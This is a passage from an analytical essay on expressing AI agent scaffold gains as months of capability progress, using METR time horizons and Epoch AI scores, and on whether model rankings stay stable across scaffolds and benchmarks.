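The last rate is probably out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That would mean roughly 25 points a year. The figure is approximate because it applies METR's estimate to Epoch AI's public scores.

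| Enhancement | Gain | Rate of progress | Worth in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code for Opus 4.5, against ReAct | No change in time horizon | Doubling in 3.6 months | 0 |
| Claude Code for Opus 4.5, against CORE-Agent | Cost per completed task divided by 3.6 | Tenfold a year | 6.6 |
| LATS on GPT-3.5, first estimate | Compute multiplier above 10 | 15-fold a year | above 10 |
| LATS on GPT-3.5, re-run | Compute multiplier of 1.6 | 15-fold a year | 2 |
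| LATS on GPT-3.5, re-run | Cost per completed task multiplied by 175 | Tenfold a year | −27 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.4 points on Epoch AI's index | 12.5 points a year | 18 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 18.4 points on Epoch AI's index | 25 points a year | 9 |

LATS is worth minus 27 months, two months or more than ten months, depending on the measure and the experiment. The negative figure means that falling prices would take 27 months to cancel the extra cost.

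The figures for Claude Code are also hard to reconcile. If METR's result has a margin of error of a factor of 2, the gain of zero months it implies could be anything from −3.6 to 3.6 months. The 6.6-month figure probably understates the benefit on CORE-Bench Hard, because it comes from a price trend that holds performance fixed, and Claude Code also raised accuracy. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about 3.6 months after Opus 4.1, so by release dates Claude Code's gain is worth 3.6 months if one measures the change between the two models with Claude Code, and about −15 months if one measures it with CORE-Agent.

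The same measure can give different results depending on whose progress is used as the baseline. At Anthropic's earlier pace, the step from GPT-4o to o3 was worth 18 months, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o.

### Errors in the trends

A figure in months includes errors from both the original measurement and the trend. For time horizons, the trend is more reliable than the measurement. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend may still have a bias that nobody outside METR can test for. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short and the true doubling time could be different.

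A solid trend on one set of tasks may not apply to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. Slower growth changes how many months of progress a given horizon gain is worth, whereas overstating every horizon by the same factor would not. If horizons on real work double every eight months, a scaffold that doubles them is worth eight months of progress on that work but only 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

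Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration in 2024 may not have extended to work whose results are hard to check. It found that growth sped up by 90% on its own index but by only 40% on METR's time horizons. The same enhancement therefore became worth 47% fewer months of progress on the index and 29% fewer on time horizons.

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is even less certain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. Over that range, the step from GPT-4o to o3 is worth between 6 and 14 months. Outsiders also can't check the rate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

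Whatever the right rates are, a gain is worth fewer months when progress is faster, because the next model overtakes it sooner. The invented enhancement from the start multiplied the time horizon by 1.6. That same gain would have been worth 4.7 months at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and is worth 2.4 months at the current rate.

The rates could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth at about tenfold per year after METR's first 2026 update, expected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time gives the same rate in November, so that measure showed no slowdown by then. Redwood Research warns against overestimating growth by taking a recent rate that already includes some acceleration and adding that acceleration again.

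Dividing a scaffold's gain by the trend in time horizons is also somewhat circular. METR picks a scaffold for each model, so the trend includes gains from better scaffolds, and the result partly compares one scaffold with others.

Expressing a gain in months is still useful for a rough decision, such as whether to spend six months building a scaffold that the next model may make unnecessary. The developer should use the trend for that kind of work and calculate with both a slow and a fast rate. Anyone publishing a figure in months should also give the original gain, the rate and the date.

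### Whether rankings hold across scaffolds

If no measure reliably gives the size of an enhancement, it might be safer to publish a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some support for this. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, it finds that rankings hold up much better than scores.

Ndzomga studied whether testers could save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks. Ndzomga proposed keeping the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails are little help in telling which agent is better. In the test most relevant here, Ndzomga chose the tasks using results from every scaffold but one, then used those tasks to predict the results of agents with the remaining scaffold.

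With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. The predicted scores were much less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the scaffold was already in the data. On Online Mind2Web, the score predictions were worse than guessing the average for every agent, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

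Ndzomga explains the difference with a simple equation:

y = αx + β + ε

Here x is an agent's score on the chosen tasks, y is its score on the full benchmark with the new scaffold, and ε is the part of y that the other terms don't explain. A new scaffold may change α and β, which would make the predicted scores inaccurate. The agents' order stays the same as long as α is positive and ε is small compared with the gaps between their scores.

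Starace cites Ndzomga's study as evidence that rank order stays stable when scaffolds change, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Ndzomga compared a ranking on some tasks with a ranking on all of them, for the same agents in the same scaffold, and didn't test whether models keep their order when the scaffold changes. The two rankings also share many results, which makes them more likely to match.

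Studies that did test this found a lot of reordering. Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between scaffolds' rankings of the same models at 0.15 (95% interval: almost zero to 0.58) on Online Mind2Web, the benchmark where Ndzomga's rankings were so stable. A tester could therefore find the best model for SeeAct using a third of the tasks and still learn very little about the best model for Browser-Use.

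SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, has the opposite pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that models mostly kept their order on it when the scaffold changed, but Ndzomga's rule failed because only four of SciCode's 65 tasks were of middling difficulty.

Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, even though Claude Code reversed the order of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. A buyer choosing between two models could miss a reversal like this by looking only at the average.

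Some apparent changes in ranking are only noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. However, Sonnet's score rose from 11 tasks to 13 when one of its runs was repeated with identical settings, which is half the largest difference between scaffolds for any model (four tasks). Sonnet stayed ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 in all four scaffolds.

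That last result fits Ndzomga's suggestion that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one. Large gaps between models probably persist through most changes of scaffold, but small ones often don't, and people usually consult leaderboards to compare models that are close.

Ndzomga's method could make enhancements cheaper to compare. It keeps only tasks of middling difficulty, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and would save about $70 of the $140 that a typical GAIA run costs on HAL. But it also inflates gains in points. If half of a benchmark's tasks are of middling difficulty and an enhancement helps only with those, a 10-point gain on the full benchmark becomes a 20-point gain on the reduced one. The method also leaves out tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, so it would miss an enhancement that made some of them possible. Ndzomga recommends a full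 run after a big jump in capability for a similar reason.

### The figures to publish

Most of the empty cells in the first table are empty because nobody published the necessary data, or didn't collect it. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators for a single file with one row for each agent and task, giving the outcome, scaffold, model and submission date. A few more columns would let readers calculate nearly every measure:

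- The outcome of each separate attempt, with and without the enhancement, including how it ended and whether a person changed the grade. Readers can then work out the gain in points and log-odds with margins of error, or apply a stricter definition of success.
- The exact model version, reasoning setting, tools and token budget for both sets of runs.
- Tokens per attempt, split into new input, text stored in the cache, text read from the cache and output, along with tool fees and a dated price list. This gives the cost per completed task and allows readers to update it when prices change. One-time costs and the cost of checking need separate entries.
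- The time a skilled person needs for each task, and whether someone measured or estimated it. With the outcomes, this is enough to fit a time horizon at any level of reliability.
- Results for a named successor, both with and without the enhancement. Two figures are necessary because the size of a generation can change with the scaffold.
- Scores on a broad set of benchmarks, including those where the enhancement does nothing, for anyone who wants to calculate a capability index.

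These data would have answered several questions that the seven cases leave open. Ndzomga could estimate the savings on HAL's benchmarks but not on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard lacks detailed costs. With token counts for each attempt, METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct would show which scaffold was cheaper.

Calculating the compute multiplier also requires scores for several plain models of known training compute, which outside testers rarely have. A developer could run the plain models itself and publish the fitted curve, or at least the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds on the same benchmark.
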